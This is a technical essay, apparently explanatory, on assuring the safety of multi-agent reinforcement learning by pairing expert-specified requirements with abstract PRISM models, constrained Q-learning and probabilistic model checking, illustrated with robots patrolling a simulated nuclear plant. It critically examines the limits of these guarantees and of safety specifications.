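# Safety assurance for multi-agent reinforcement learning through expert specification, abstract models, constrained learning and formal verification

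## Learning teams, probabilistic models and what it means to assure safety

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards how to act in an environment that they all change. The agents may be robots, vehicles or control software. Much of the interest in making them safe comes from their use in places where people would rather not go. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, mention search and rescue and the robots that worked in the Fukushima nuclear plant after the disaster. The agents learn by trial and error, which does not by itself guarantee that they avoid harm, either while they learn or afterwards.

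One answer is a pipeline that combines learning with formal verification. A domain expert states the hazards, the requirements and the relevant facts about the environment. Engineers turn these into a small model of the environment, called the abstract model. A model checker, a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formally written requirement, then helps them find team behaviour that meets the requirements in that model. The agents learn only within the limits of that behaviour. To judge such a pipeline, one needs to know how the agents learn, what a model checker computes and what "safe" means at each stage, since its meaning changes.

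### Learning from rewards

A single-agent problem is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is used when T and R are unknown, because otherwise the best policy can be calculated directly.

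In Q-learning, the algorithm on which the methods below build, the agent keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a). Each is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of this gap that the agent closes. Suppose the estimate for "go north" is 2. The robot goes north, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state whose best action has an estimate of 5. The experiments in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) began with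 α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. With these values, the new evidence is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, the gap is 3.95, and the estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × 3.95 = 2.395.

The agent has to try its actions, including the bad ones, to learn what they do. A common rule has it act at random with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. Mason and colleagues set ε to 0.8 in their plain Q-learning experiment. Random actions are harmless in a simulator but may break a real robot. The benefit of exploring is that Q-learning provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

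### Several learners at once

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) defines it by a state space, an action set and a reward function for each agent, a discount factor, and a transition function that depends on the joint action (the actions of all agents together). A joint policy consists of one policy per agent. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward.

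Treating the team as a single agent that picks joint actions makes the numbers of actions and states grow quickly as agents are added. Three robots with four actions each have 64 joint actions. In a flag-collecting task that El Mqirmi and colleagues adapted from Mason's work, the number of states rises from about 15,000 with one agent to about 820 million with three. Many researchers therefore use independent learners, where each agent keeps its own Q-table over its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Riley and colleagues chose this approach because it needs few assumptions about what the agents can observe of one another, which suits settings where communication is unreliable.

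The value of an agent's action can change as other agents learn. For example, two robots, A and B, share a narrow doorway. A earns 1 if it goes through alone and loses 1 if both enter together. Early in training, B enters one time in five, so entering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to A, and A's estimate rises towards that figure. But B is also learning, and later it enters seven times in ten. The same action in the same state is now worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to A, only because B's behaviour has changed. The convergence theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, but B's learning changes the probabilities A faces.

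This matters for safety as well as performance. Mason and colleagues assume that their single agent trains long enough to find an optimal policy, and they warn that a suboptimal one may violate the safety requirements. A theorem supports that assumption for one Q-learner, at least in the limit, but there is no such theorem for a team of independent learners.

### A model small enough to check by hand

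Consider a robot that has to get through a contaminated corridor. The model has three states: corridor, damaged and goal. In the corridor the robot can drive fast or carefully, and each attempt ends with the robot at the goal, damaged, or still in the corridor. If it is damaged, a crew repairs it at a cost of 10 and puts it back in the corridor.

| Action | To goal | To damaged | Stays in corridor | Cost per attempt |
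|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2 |

Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which everything left is chance. Take the fast policy and let x be the probability that the robot, starting in the corridor, ever reaches the damaged state. Either it gets there on this attempt, or it stays in the corridor and faces the same probability again:

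x = 0.1 + 0.2x, so x = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

Let E be the expected cost of reaching the goal. The robot pays 1 for the attempt. With probability 0.2 it starts again, and with probability 0.1 it pays for the repair and then starts again:

E = 1 + 0.2E + 0.1 × (10 + E), so E = 2 / 0.7 ≈ 2.86

The same equations for the careful policy give a damage probability of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and an expected cost of 2.2 / 0.48 ≈ 4.58. The careful policy therefore has a lower damage probability than the fast policy but a higher expected cost.

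Probabilistic model checking, also called quantitative verification, uses a program to do this calculation over all the states of a much larger model. The usual tools are PRISM and Storm. A model checker's result covers every run the model allows, whereas simulation gives an estimate from a sample of runs.

The requirements go into a logic called probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. Its central operator is P, for probability. The property

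P≤0.05 [ F damaged ]

means "the probability of eventually reaching a damaged state is at most 0.05". F stands for "eventually", G for "always", X for "in the next state" and U for "until", and one can add a limit on the number of steps to F or U. Mason and colleagues give the example P≥0.95 [ ¬RoomA U goal ]: with probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches the goal without entering room A on the way. If the user writes "=?" in place of the bound, PRISM returns the probability itself instead of true or false.

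Until a policy is fixed, an MDP satisfies a property only if the property holds under every possible policy. The corridor model therefore does not satisfy P≤0.05 [ F damaged ], because driving fast violates it, although the model does satisfy it under the careful policy. Synthesis is the search for a policy that makes a property true.

The operator R, for reward, bounds an expected amount, often a cost. R≤5 [ F goal ] means "the expected cost accumulated before reaching the goal is at most 5", and both policies satisfy it. Other forms of R bound the expected total up to step k or the expected amount at step k.

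The reward operator R can mislead when a run might never reach its target. Suppose no crew can reach the corridor, so that damage is permanent. The fast robot then reaches the goal with probability 0.875. PRISM's manual page *Reward-based properties* defines the expected reward up to a target as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. PRISM's developers chose this deliberately, because a run that never arrives usually keeps accumulating penalties. The convention is cautious for an upper limit on penalties but lenient for a lower limit on something desirable. Mason and colleagues require R>2 [ F goal ], an expected total of more than two flags collected before the goal, in a building where capture ends the mission. Under PRISM's definition, any policy that sometimes gets the robot caught would pass, because its expected reward would be infinite. They report finite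 values, so presumably their calculation also stopped counting at capture. El Mqirmi and colleagues avoid the problem by counting rewards up to the end of every agent's run, whether it ends in arrival or capture.

### Four things people call "safe"

People may call a learned policy safe because training penalised harm, because the average cost stayed under a limit, or because someone proved a property of a model. None of these claims is assurance, which means having good reason to believe that the deployed system will not do unacceptable harm.

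A penalty is the easiest safety measure to add, but it gives the weakest guarantee. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes. It picks up one item at no risk, two items with a 0.1 probability of damage, or three items with a 0.3 probability. Damage carries a penalty of 10, so the expected return is the value of the items minus 10 times the probability of damage. The robot learns to take the route with the highest expected return.

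| Value of one item | One item, risk 0 | Two items, risk 0.1 | Three items, risk 0.3 | Risk the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.3 |

The penalty is the same in every row, but a manager who doubles the value of an item from 1.5 to 3, perhaps to get the work done sooner, triples the risk. The manager could raise the penalty to compensate. With items worth 3, it would have to exceed 30 before the robot returned to the riskless route. Calculating that threshold requires the damage probabilities, and anyone who has those can state the limit on risk directly.

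The experiments also support this, though some do so more strongly than others. Mason and colleagues trained a robot to collect flags in a building with security cameras. It earned 1 for each flag and 1 for reaching the goal; if captured, it lost 1 and all its flags. They wanted it to reach the goal with probability at least 0.75, but after 20 million training episodes plain Q-learning managed only 0.72. One of their verified policies later achieved 0.78 with a higher expected reward (4.5 against 4.01), so plain Q-learning had not found the best policy for its own reward. At least part of the shortfall was therefore due to poor convergence rather than the penalty for capture.

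In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason (2018) ran the same task with a version of Q-learning that has a risk parameter. Positive values give more weight to outcomes that are worse than expected, and negative values give more weight to those that are better. Raising the parameter from −0.9 to 0.9 increased the probability of reaching the goal from 0.47 to 1. Of the values he tried, those from 0.2 to 0.7 satisfied both the safety requirement and the one on flags, and he knew of no way to find them except trial and error. Each trial is a complete training run, during which the agent can be captured.

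Rewards work even less well when a requirement sets both a minimum and a maximum. Mason's other task was a system that prompts a person with dementia through washing their hands. It was supposed to call the caregiver with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 per wash, often enough to give the person regular human company but rarely enough to spare the staff. Plain Q-learning called the caregiver about four times in 10,000 washes. With the risk parameter at 0.9, the system called every time. Some settings did produce probabilities within the range, but Mason attributed this to estimates that were still changing when training stopped. An agent that maximises reward chooses whichever option earns more reward, so it has no reason to call the caregiver only some of the time. Three verified policies gave probabilities of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18, all within the required range.

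Constraining average cost solves part of this problem. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the current standard form, a constrained Markov game, in which each agent has a cost function and a threshold, and the team maximises its reward while keeping every agent's average cost within its threshold. The limit stays the same when the task reward changes. If the cost is 1 at the first damage and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the probability of damage. With other cost functions, the average can hide rare but severe harm, since a threshold of 1 allows a hundred units of harm in one run out of a hundred as well as one unit in every run. The algorithm also has to estimate the average from the runs it is learning from, so it may exceed the limit during training and meet it only approximately at the end. In a team, each agent's cost depends on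 the joint action, so a robot can exceed its limit because of something a teammate did.

A proof gives stronger assurance than testing because it doesn't depend on a sample of runs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that tests alone cannot rule out rare failures. They also distinguish proofs about a single decision from proofs about whole runs, because a policy can pass the check at every step and still lead to harm as small errors build up. PCTL properties such as P≤0.05 [ F damaged ] are about whole runs.

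But they are about whole runs *of the model*. The careful robot's damage probability of 0.04 met the limit of 0.05, but it was calculated from an assumed 0.02 per attempt. If the true value is 0.03, and the chance of reaching the goal is lower by the same amount, the robot reaches the damaged state with probability 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06. This exceeds the limit, even though the proof about the model is still correct. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that their method's guarantees may not hold where the abstract model fails to capture the problem.

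Assurance therefore requires both a proof and reasons to believe that the property captures the hazard, that the model is close enough to the real environment, that the agents learned to behave as the model assumes, and that all of this remains true in use. Engineers present these reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

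### From one agent to a team

Mason and his colleagues at the University of York, working with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, first developed the pipeline for a single agent and called it assured reinforcement learning. For the camera-guarded building, they made an abstract model that treats each room as one place, which cut the number of states from 14,976 to 448. This still left about 4 × 10⁹⁹ possible abstract policies, so they drew 10,000 at random, checked them with PRISM and found 14 that met both requirements. They picked three with different balances between flags and safety, and for each one trained a robot that could not take actions the abstract policy ruled out. Training took 100,000 episodes instead of 20 million, and the learned policies reached the goal with probabilities of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.78, matching those PRISM had computed.

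The robot is held to one policy, although 14 had passed. Allowing all 14 could be unsafe, because a learner that mixes the choices of safe policies can produce an unsafe one. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), which had already restricted a learner to verified choices in a similar way, gives an example. Its small MDP has four policies, three of which keep the probability of reaching a bad state within a limit of 0.3. A learner free to mix the choices of those three can produce the fourth, which reaches the bad state with probability 0.36.

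The weak point in Mason's experiment is the camera data. Each doorway had a spot the camera covered poorly and a spot in full view. The abstract model used only the figures for the poorly covered spots, assuming that a trained robot would learn to cross there. Room A has one door, so a visit means two crossings. The robot escapes detection with probability 0.94² ≈ 0.88 if it crosses at the poorly covered spot both times, but only 0.82² ≈ 0.67 if it crosses in full view, which is already below the required 0.75. The guarantee therefore applies only after training, and only if the robot has learned to cross where the camera coverage is poor.

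In 2021 two groups extended the method to teams, and both called the result assured multi-agent reinforcement learning, or AMARL. The York method, from Riley and colleagues, continues Mason's approach, using a hand-built abstract model for two robots that patrol a simulated nuclear plant. The Imperial College London method, from El Mqirmi and colleagues, puts three agents in the guarded building and generates the abstract model automatically. It blocks forbidden actions with a shield, a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It also treats the cameras differently, checking safety on a version of the model in which every crossing happens in full view, so that the limits should hold while the agents are still learning where to walk.

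## The pipeline from start to finish: two robots in a nuclear plant

In the first published example of the York method, Riley and colleagues simulated a nuclear plant with six rooms, numbered 0 to 5, and hallways between them. Two robots must together visit every room three times. Their batteries are limited, and room 4 is so radioactive that a long stay can damage the robots.

The work has three stages: building the abstract model, finding a joint policy that meets the requirements in that model, and learning in a detailed simulator within the limits of that policy. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022), a doctoral thesis, splits this work into four stages by separating the analysis of the problem from the building of the model. The thesis gives a practical reason for settling the requirements before building anything, which is that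 they affect what the model has to keep track of.

### What the expert supplies

In a companion paper, *Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Quantitative Verification* (Riley, 2021), the domain expert must provide the requirements, written in PCTL, and a high-level model of the problem before learning can begin. To produce these, the expert has to know which rooms connect, how much battery each route uses, where the hazards are and how likely each one is to cause damage.

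For the plant, the requirements begin as ordinary sentences:

- C1: the robots visit each room at least three times.
- C2: they complete all their tasks without exhausting their batteries.
- C3: they spend as little time as possible in room 4.

C1 describes the job. C2 is about safety, because someone would have to enter the plant to fetch a robot with a flat battery. C3 is also about safety, but a model checker can't check whether it holds until someone replaces "as little as possible" with a number.

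The expert also supplies the risk of each way through room 4:

| Route through room 4 | Risk of damage | Time inside |
|---|---|---|
| In and out by Hallway A | 0.03 | 30 seconds |
| In by one hallway and out by the other | 0.04 | 34 seconds |
| In and out by Hallway D | 0.07 | 46 seconds |

Using Hallway D both ways takes about 50% longer than using Hallway A both ways and more than doubles the risk. Riley and colleagues chose these values for the example. In a real plant, someone would have to measure the radiation and find out how much the robots' electronics can tolerate.

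According to the thesis, this knowledge need not be complete, but it must be accurate and cover everything that bears on the requirements. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning is attractive where explicit models are unavailable or difficult to build, yet the York method needs an explicit model in those same settings. Riley and colleagues reply that the model can leave out everything irrelevant to the requirements, which does reduce the work. But someone must still know how much battery each route uses and how risky it is, and in a damaged plant those may be the hardest facts to get.

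### From a building to a small model

In the abstract model, each room is one place and each route between two rooms is one action. A robot in room 3, for example, has six actions. It can go to room 0, to room 5, to room 1 by either of two routes, or to room 4 by either of two hallways.

The robots' positions don't show how many times each room has been visited, so the model needs a visit counter for each room to check C1. Each counter has four possible values (0, 1, 2, and 3 or more). Two robots in six rooms have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of positions, and the six counters have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of values. Together that makes 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 possible states, although the robots cannot reach all of them.

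Without the abstraction, the model would have far more states. If it divided each room into 100 positions, the two robots would have 600 × 600 = 360,000 combinations of positions, and the model would have about 1.5 billion states.

Riley and colleagues leave travel time, the exact path a robot takes and all movement within rooms out of the model. They include battery use, but assume that every trip uses as much battery as the longest path between the two places. A real trip may be shorter and leave the robot with more battery than the model predicts. The assumption therefore errs on the safe side for the battery, but it has no effect on whether the risk figures for room 4 are right.

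### Reading the PRISM code

The engineers write the model in the input language of PRISM. The file for this kind of model opens with the keyword `mdp`, which, as PRISM's documentation explains, is for models that contain decisions as well as chance. Most of the file consists of commands, and this one lets robot 1 go from room 0 to room 1:

```
[visit0_1_1] !done & r1=0 & visits1<N ->
    1:(r1'=1)&(visits1'=visits1+1);
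```

According to PRISM's manual, a command has a label in square brackets, a guard, an arrow, and then one or more updates with their probabilities. The guard is the condition under which the command is available. An exclamation mark means "not" and & means "and". Piece by piece:

- `[visit0_1_1]` is the label. It stands for a move from room 0 to room 1 by robot 1.
- `!done` means that the patrol is not yet complete.
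- `r1=0` means that robot 1 is now in room 0.
- `visits1<N` means that room 1 has had fewer than N visits, where N is a constant set at the top of the file.
- `1:` is the probability of the update that follows, so the move always succeeds.
- `(r1'=1)` puts robot 1 in room 1. The prime marks the value after the move.
- `(visits1'=visits1+1)` adds one to the counter for room 1.

A matching command, labelled `visit0_1_2`, moves robot 2 in the same way. Both commands raise the same counter, because C1 requires three visits to each room and doesn't specify which robot makes them.

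Separate blocks define the amounts that add up over the patrol. The block named "energy" contains the line `[visit0_1_1] true : 3;`, which adds 3 to a running total each time robot 1 makes this move. Here `true` means there is no further condition. Going from room 0 to room 2 adds 1.5, and going to room 3 adds 2. The model adds up the risks of room 4 in the same way.

Riley's thesis includes the full model for a similar plant with eight places to visit, two of them irradiated. The model has 72 movement commands for two robots. Riley wrote a program that generates such files from a table that lists, for each pair of places, whether a robot can make the trip and the reward and penalty for making it. In the printed model, the patrol is complete only when every counter has reached three and neither robot is still at an irradiated place. Without the second condition, the robots could finish the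 patrol at irradiated places, and the risk of leaving them would not be counted.

The code also shows how the model differs from the simulator. Each command moves one robot, so the robots take turns, and a single policy chooses which robot moves and where at each step. The model is therefore an MDP with one decision-maker rather than a Markov game, even though it describes a team. In the simulator, each robot learns and decides for itself.

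The guard `visits1<N` also limits the length of a run. Every move raises a counter, and no robot can enter a room that has already had N visits, so every run of the model ends after at most 6N moves, or 18 if N is 3. In the simulator, a robot can wander between two rooms until its battery is flat, but this cannot happen in the model.

Finally, every move in this model succeeds with probability 1, and there is no damaged state like the one in the earlier corridor example. PRISM allows a command to have several outcomes, so an engineer could write a trip through room 4 that succeeds with probability 0.97 and ends in damage with probability 0.03. Riley and colleagues add up the risks instead. Three trips at 0.03 give a total of 0.09. If the trips are independent, the probability of at least one damaging trip is 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.087, so the sum slightly overestimates the risk and the simplification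 is cautious.

### From three requirements to one policy

The engineers then turn the requirements into properties with definite limits. The word "finished" marks the states in which the patrol is complete.

| Requirement | Limit | Property |
|---|---|---|
| C1: visit every room three times | Probability at least 0.80 | P≥0.80 [ F finished ] |
| C2: do not exhaust the batteries | Battery not below 0.35 | R≥0.35 [ F finished ] |
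| C3: limit exposure in room 4 | Total risk at most 0.20 | R≤0.20 [ F finished ] |

The limits are less restrictive than they look. If the robots enter room 4 exactly three times, they exceed the risk limit of 0.20 only if they use Hallway D in both directions every time, which gives a total of 0.21. If they always use Hallway A, six visits total 0.18, and the seventh takes them over the limit. The risk limit therefore mainly rules out unnecessary visits. The limit of 0.80 on finishing has even less effect. Since every move succeeds, a policy that fixes each move either always completes the patrol or never does. The battery property has a different problem, because the energy block counts the energy the robots use, while the requirement is about how much they have left.

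PRISM can also compute the best value that any policy achieves. For example, the query `Pmax=?` returns the highest probability. Riley and colleagues use the minimising form of the R operator to look for a policy with low battery use and low risk. These aims can conflict, since the shortest way to the next room may lead through more radiation. The model checker may then return several policies, such as one that saves battery and one that lowers the risk, and the user chooses between them. In the thesis, the candidates are Pareto-optimal: no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. For the six-room plant, the companion paper reports a single policy.

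When no policy meets all the requirements, Riley and colleagues suggest going back to the first stage and changing the safety constraints. The thesis points out that if the model is accurate, the lack of a policy is a useful result, because it means nobody should deploy the team. These positions are compatible only if the engineers have a reason to change the constraints other than the missing policy. Raising the risk limit from 0.20 to 0.25 is reasonable if the original figure was stricter than the hazard required, but otherwise the new limit allows a policy that is too dangerous.

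The policy is a list of moves. Each line gives the room a robot leaves, the room it enters and the robot's number. The published extract starts with `2_0_2`, so robot 2 goes from room 2 to room 0. Robot 1 then goes from room 3 to room 1 and back, twice. After these five moves, rooms 1 and 3 have had two visits each and room 0 has had one. PRISM outputs a choice for each of thousands of states in no useful order, so Riley wrote another program that produces the list by following the chosen moves from the initial state to the end. A simple list is possible only because each move has one outcome. If a robot could be damaged on the way, the policy would need instructions for both cases.

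### Learning within the policy

In the last stage, the engineers remove actions that go against the abstract policy. In the plant, this divided the work so that each robot had two rooms to itself and shared the other two. Riley and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that remove every risky action. A ban on room 4 would protect the robots from radiation but make the mission impossible. Their method allows the visits the mission needs and limits the total risk.

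The simulator runs on ROS, a common software framework for robots, and the same software can control physical machines. The simulated robots use lasers to locate themselves. Each robot chooses its next patrol point and the route to it, and the simulator works out the journey. The learners therefore choose between much the same moves as the abstract policy, which makes the limits easy to transfer. In Mason's guarded building, one abstract move stood for many small steps that the robot had to learn. Here the robots mostly have to learn the order of their visits and how to share the common rooms.

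A robot earns a reward each time it reaches a room, and the reward is larger the longer the room has gone unvisited. It earns more for moves that should use little battery. Riley and colleagues describe no reward or penalty for radiation, although a failure ends the episode.

Both robots use Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.7 and an exploration rate of 0.5. Riley and colleagues chose these values by experimenting with both the constrained and the unconstrained robots. With so much random exploration, restricting the available actions has a large effect. The discount factor is low for a task of this length. A full patrol takes at least 18 visits, or nine per robot if they share the work equally, and a reward nine moves ahead is discounted to 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04 of its value. The robots therefore give little weight to the end of the patrol, when a battery is most likely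 to run out.

### Two hundred episodes with and without the constraints

Riley and colleagues trained one team without constraints and one with them, for 200 episodes each. The unconstrained team needed more than 150 episodes before it completed the patrol consistently. Until then, robot 1 often ran out of battery, and the team exceeded the permitted exposure in room 4. The high exposure came from policies that never completed the patrol, because the robots carried on until something failed. The final policy completed the patrol but broke the battery requirement.

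The constrained team learned to complete the patrol sooner, and its total risk was steady and never went above the limit. The unconstrained team's final policy did better on radiation, with a risk of 9 (presumably per cent), the lowest possible for three visits. It had no reward for avoiding radiation, so it probably reached this figure because the quickest way through room 4 is also the least exposed. The constrained team had a somewhat higher risk, but it stayed within all its limits once it had learned to save battery.

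Riley and colleagues write that the constrained robots' battery was above the requirement "from very early on" and that the robots quickly learned to conserve it. This is weaker than a guarantee that holds from the first episode. The way the constraints work may explain why. The verified policy uses robot 1's moves between rooms 1 and 3 a fixed number of times. If the engineers only delete the moves that the policy never uses, robot 1 can still repeat these two moves more often than the policy does, and each repetition uses battery. Riley and colleagues do not describe a limit on repetitions. In a later experiment in the thesis, constrained Q-learners were still running out of battery at episode 130.

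One small simulated plant is enough to show that engineers can carry out the method from start to finish. They can turn three sentences into a verified policy and that policy into limits on two separate learners, and the team can still learn its job in 200 episodes. This was not obvious beforehand, because the limits could have left the robots unable to finish.

The experiment provides much less evidence about how reliable the result is. Riley and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much either team's results depended on luck. Successive episodes of one training run aren't independent, but even if the 200 constrained episodes had been, a record with no breaches of the risk limit would be compatible with a breach in about one episode in 70. The comparison also favours the constraints, because the unconstrained robots had no reward for avoiding radiation and a discount factor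 that gave little weight to later battery problems. The result therefore doesn't show that constraints are better than a carefully designed reward.

The experiment also cannot show that the risk figures are right. The lowest result, 0.09, is exactly three times the 0.03 in the expert's table, which suggests that Riley and colleagues scored the robots with the same figures they put into the model. If so, staying under 0.20 shows only that the robots kept to the permitted moves, and the results would have been the same if the true risk of each visit were five times as high.

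### The argument in five premises

For assurance, a plant operator needs more than two robots that kept to their limits in a simulator. The pipeline provides it if five premises are true:

1. The properties capture the harms that matter.
2. The abstract model is faithful to the real environment for those properties, or errs on the safe side.
3. The chosen abstract policy provably meets the properties in the model.
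4. Whatever the constrained learners do, during training and afterwards, stays within that policy.
5. Conditions remain as modelled.

The reasoning starts from the proof in premise 3, which is about a policy in a model. The proof applies to the robots because, by premise 4, they behave only in ways it covers. With premise 2, the limits on risk and battery also hold in the real plant, and with premise 5 they continue to hold as long as the team is in use. Premise 1 is needed to conclude that a team with these properties does no unacceptable harm.

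The team can still do harm if just one of the five premises is false. Suppose the robots collide in a hallway and one of them blocks the exit. All three properties can still hold, because none of them covers collisions, so premise 1 is false. Or suppose the chosen policy sends the robots into room 4 by Hallway A and out by Hallway D three times, for a total risk of 0.12. If debris on the floor slows them down and raises the true risk to 0.07 per visit, the total is 0.21. Premise 2 is then false, although the proof about the model is still correct.

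Premise 3 can fail even though a program does the checking, because the program checks only what the engineers' query specifies. The thesis gives a query that minimises battery use and risk together but sets no limit on either. A Pareto-optimal policy can therefore exceed the risk limit, for instance by using Hallway D in both directions on all three visits to save battery. Someone has to compare the figures for the chosen policy with the requirements.

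Premise 4 fails if a robot that is allowed to enter room 4 by Hallway A does so seven times. It never makes a forbidden move, but the total risk is again 0.21. Premise 5 fails if a leak contaminates room 5 a month after deployment. The thesis includes methods for repairing a model that has become wrong, but until a person or sensor detects the leak, the robots keep visiting room 5 as though it were clean.

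A false premise removes the operator's reason for believing that the team is safe, even if no harm follows. The robots may never meet in a hallway, and the leak may be too small to matter.

The York researchers acknowledge much of this. Riley and colleagues state that their guarantees relate to the model that PRISM analyses. According to the thesis, assurance depends on accurate knowledge of the environment and enough time for the learning to converge, and without these the constraints assure nothing. The first condition belongs to premise 2, and the second belongs to premise 4 because it concerns what the robots learn. Other claims sound unconditional. The companion paper, for example, says that agents learning within the constraints "are guaranteed not to violate the safety requirements", which is true only under the conditions that the same researchers set out elsewhere.

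The conclusion depends on five premises, which also limits how confident anyone can be in it. Suppose an operator is 95 per cent confident in each premise. The probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 if they are independent, and 0.75 if no two can be false at once. A model checker can prove only premise 3, and complete certainty about that premise would raise these figures to about 0.81 and 0.80.

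## Specification: turning an expert's hazards into formal properties

Premise 1 is that the properties capture the harms that matter. A model checker can't check this, because a model can still satisfy properties that misstate or omit a hazard. People have to notice the hazard, put it into words, choose a limit and write a formula, and the meaning can change at each step.

### Finding the hazards

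Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses an operator wants to prevent and works backwards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to software that contains machine learning. The analyst lists the losses, then the hazards that could lead to them, and then inverts each hazard into a constraint, a condition that prevents it. For the nuclear plant with two robots, one such chain might be:

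- Loss: a worker receives a radiation dose while fetching a robot.
- Hazard: a robot is inside the plant without enough charge to get out.
- Constraint: every robot always has enough charge to reach the exit.

This constraint is stricter than requirement C2 in the plant example, which is to complete all tasks without exhausting the batteries. A robot that finishes its last visit in the farthest room with 1% of its charge left meets C2 as worded, but someone has to fetch it. Riley and colleagues may have set the formal limit of 0.35 to cover the trip back out, although they don't say so.

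The analyst next lists who or what controls each part of the system and looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some circumstances. The analyst usually asks what happens if the controller fails to give a command, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long. For example, the command "enter room 4" is unsafe when the robot's battery is low, and also when a teammate is blocking Hallway A, because the robot may then have to leave by the slower Hallway D. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the analyst asks similar questions using a fixed list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse" (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026).

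Some constraints say what the system must do once something has gone wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems, writes these as if-then statements. For the plant, one could be "if a robot's battery is low, it leaves room 4 promptly", which in PCTL might become

P≥1 [ G ( low → P≥0.99 [ F≤5 outside4 ] ) ]

The formula means that whenever the battery is low, the robot is certain to have a probability of at least 0.99 of being outside room 4 within five steps. None of the plant's three published properties is a response property of this kind.

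The York method doesn't prescribe a hazard analysis. Riley writes that the safety constraints come from "accurately discerning the needs of the problem scenario", but his account of this stage doesn't include a procedure for doing so. STPA would fit there, though *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and says that engineers use it mainly where severe losses are possible, as in aviation.

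The pipeline needs its properties before the agents start to learn, but some hazards come from what they learn. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the analysis to an agent that has already been trained. The analyst defines losses, hazards and constraints as usual, then looks for loss scenarios by experimenting on the agent instead of analysing the control structure, and retrains the agent to remove them. A team using the York method could run a conventional analysis before building the model, then experiment on the trained robots to find what that analysis missed.

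### Where a limit of 0.20 comes from

Riley and colleagues add numerical bounds to the plant's requirements so that PRISM can analyse them. They give no source for the values 0.80, 0.35 and 0.20. Riley's thesis sets the limit on damage at 10% for a plant with two irradiated patrol points and at 20% for a plant with one. It doesn't explain why the limits differ, even though two identical robots patrol each plant.

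Placeholder numbers are reasonable in a demonstration, but an operator would have to derive real ones, starting with the period they cover. The limit of 0.20 applies to one patrol. If the robots ran at that limit and patrols were independent, the chance of completing ten patrols undamaged would be 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

Suppose the operator instead starts with a yearly limit and accepts a 10% chance of damage over 50 patrols. The limit per patrol is then 1 − 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.002. The lowest risk any complete patrol can achieve in the plant model is 0.09, which is far above this limit, so no policy can meet it. The operator would need better shielding, fewer visits or a different risk budget, and it is better to learn this before training. A limit of 0.20 per patrol hides the problem because a policy can meet it.

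In the Imperial method, El Mqirmi and colleagues require a capture probability below 0.15 for agent 1 and below 0.3 for agents 2 and 3, because some robots may be more valuable than others. This justifies the order of the limits but not their values, which matter because only one of the 1,000 joint policies they generated met all the constraints. Under that policy, the cameras catch agent 2 with probability 0.297, so a limit of 0.29 for agent 2 would have ruled out all 1,000.

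### "All agents" and "any agent"

Besides these individual limits, El Mqirmi and colleagues have a safety property for the team, S1, which reads in English "All agents will be caught with probability < 0.15". The formula, P<0.15 [ F captured_all ], limits the probability that the cameras catch all three agents in the same run. The English wording could also mean that each agent has less than a 0.15 chance of capture.

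| What the operator may want to limit | Event | Probability under the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the whole team | Cameras catch all three agents | 0 |
| Loss of any robot | Cameras catch at least one agent | Between 0.297 and 0.473 |
| Loss of a particular robot | Cameras catch agent 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 0.297 and 0.176 respectively |

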